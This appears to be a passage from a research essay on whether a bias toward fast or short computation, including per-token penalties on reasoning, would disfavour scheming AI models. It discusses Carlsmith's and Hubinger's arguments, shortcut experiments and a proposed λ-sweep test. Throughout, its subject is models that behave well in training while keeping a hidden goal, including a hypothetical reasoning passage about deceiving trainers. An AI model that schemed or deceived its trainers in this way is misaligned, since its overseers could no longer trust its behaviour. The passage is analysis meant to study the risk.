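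Carlsmith weighs these "speed costs" against a possible advantage in simplicity. Many different long-term goals would lead a schemer to behave well in training, so training might find one that is easier to specify than the intended goal. In a rough calculation, a hypothetical model has 1,000 layers and can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence. Deciding to play along takes ten of those steps, or about 0.1% of the available computation, while a simpler goal might save 0.0001% of the parameters. Carlsmith's best guess is that the speed costs matter more.

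The calculation has important caveats. A model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, or store the conclusion to avoid repeating it. Both percentages are so small that they might have no effect unless training optimises the model very hard. Carlsmith calls this room for inefficiency "slack" and thinks both effects could easily be too small to distinguish from noise.

Extra reasoning could count against a schemer in two ways. It could make the model worse at its task, which training would penalise as usual, or training could favour fast computation regardless of performance. Only the second depends on the kind of speed bias that early shortcuts might indicate.

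Hubinger agrees that a preference for speed disadvantages deceptive models, but doubts that it will prevent deception. Companies build larger models because extra computation improves them, so a strong preference for speed would make models less competitive. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger adds that a strong enough penalty on time can favour memorised lookup tables over general rules. A model could also run its own search for a method, and the fastest search might find a simple method instead of a fast one.

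Part of Hubinger's evidence in *Musings on the Speed Prior* is that the smallest models able to fit their training data often generalise badly. One reader replied that those experiments vary a network's width, and that networks of equal depth run at about the same speed. Hubinger accepts that a penalty on depth may do less harm, since models with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well. His argument is therefore more compatible with a bias against serial steps than with one against computation in general.

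### From image features to goals

A comment on *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* cites research on minimal depth that suggests ordinary training already favours shallow networks. It proposes studying the mechanism as a way to adjust a model's speed bias. Shortcut experiments are only weakly relevant to scheming.

One reason is that the two effects differ greatly in scale. In Murali and colleagues' VGG16, the white patch lowered the average prediction depth by about 30% of the network's depth, while the difference in Carlsmith's calculation is 0.1%, or ten steps in 10,000. The comparison is rough because prediction depth doesn't count computational steps. Still, a bias strong enough to favor the patch over the character could be far too weak to matter when the difference is 0.1%.

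Selecting between image patterns also differs from selecting between goals. In a small classifier, one pattern may be easier to detect or more common than the other. A large model's goal would affect its behaviour across many kinds of input, and a schemer and an honest model could give identical answers throughout training. Nobody has shown that whatever leads a network to rely on the background instead of the bird also determines which goal a large model learns.

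Factual shortcuts are a closer comparison, because a schemer's reasoning from its goal to "do well in training" resembles answering a question that requires an intermediate step. Models sometimes replace such a chain with a direct association. That could help if the model then did its task and no longer used the hidden goal. But it could also remove the extra reasoning that makes scheming slower while leaving the goal in place. Carlsmith considers both possibilities.

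A speed bias would discourage long chains of reasoning, so it could also favour crude stand-ins for what developers want, such as answers that look correct at a glance. A model that relied on them might not be a schemer, but it could still behave badly in new situations.

### When extra steps carry a price

The fixed-cost objection doesn't apply to the written reasoning of current language models. Each extra token requires another pass through the network, and developers can charge for it during training:

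reward = score for the answer − λ × number of tokens

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and λ is 0.00002. A 5,000-token chain of reasoning is then penalised 0.1 points, and a 50-token passage about deceiving the trainers adds 0.001 to that penalty. The penalty favours leaving the passage out, but the effect is a thousand times smaller than the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

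*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* predicts that a mild penalty of this kind would not remove a short scheming passage if a model began training with one at the start of its reasoning, because training has too much slack and explores too few alternatives. GRPO, the training method discussed in the post, samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every sample contains the passage, there is no answer without it to compare against. The prediction would fail if the model sometimes skipped the passage by chance and the small advantage of doing so accumulated over many updates.

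Penalizing a model for each token it writes also differs from limiting its number of layers, because the model can write more on some questions than on others. Hubinger suggests that written reasoning may create pressure to keep computation short on average. A model would then have a reason to skip any scheming on easy questions, but on hard ones the extra reasoning might still be worth the penalty.

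Hu and colleagues found that reasoning models didn't use more of their layers than the models they came from, so their extra computation seems to come mainly from writing more tokens. Researchers could therefore test the effect of a penalty on steps by training the same reasoning model with several values of λ on questions that contain a shortcut. If reliance on the shortcut rose with λ while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed the same, the penalty would be the likely cause.
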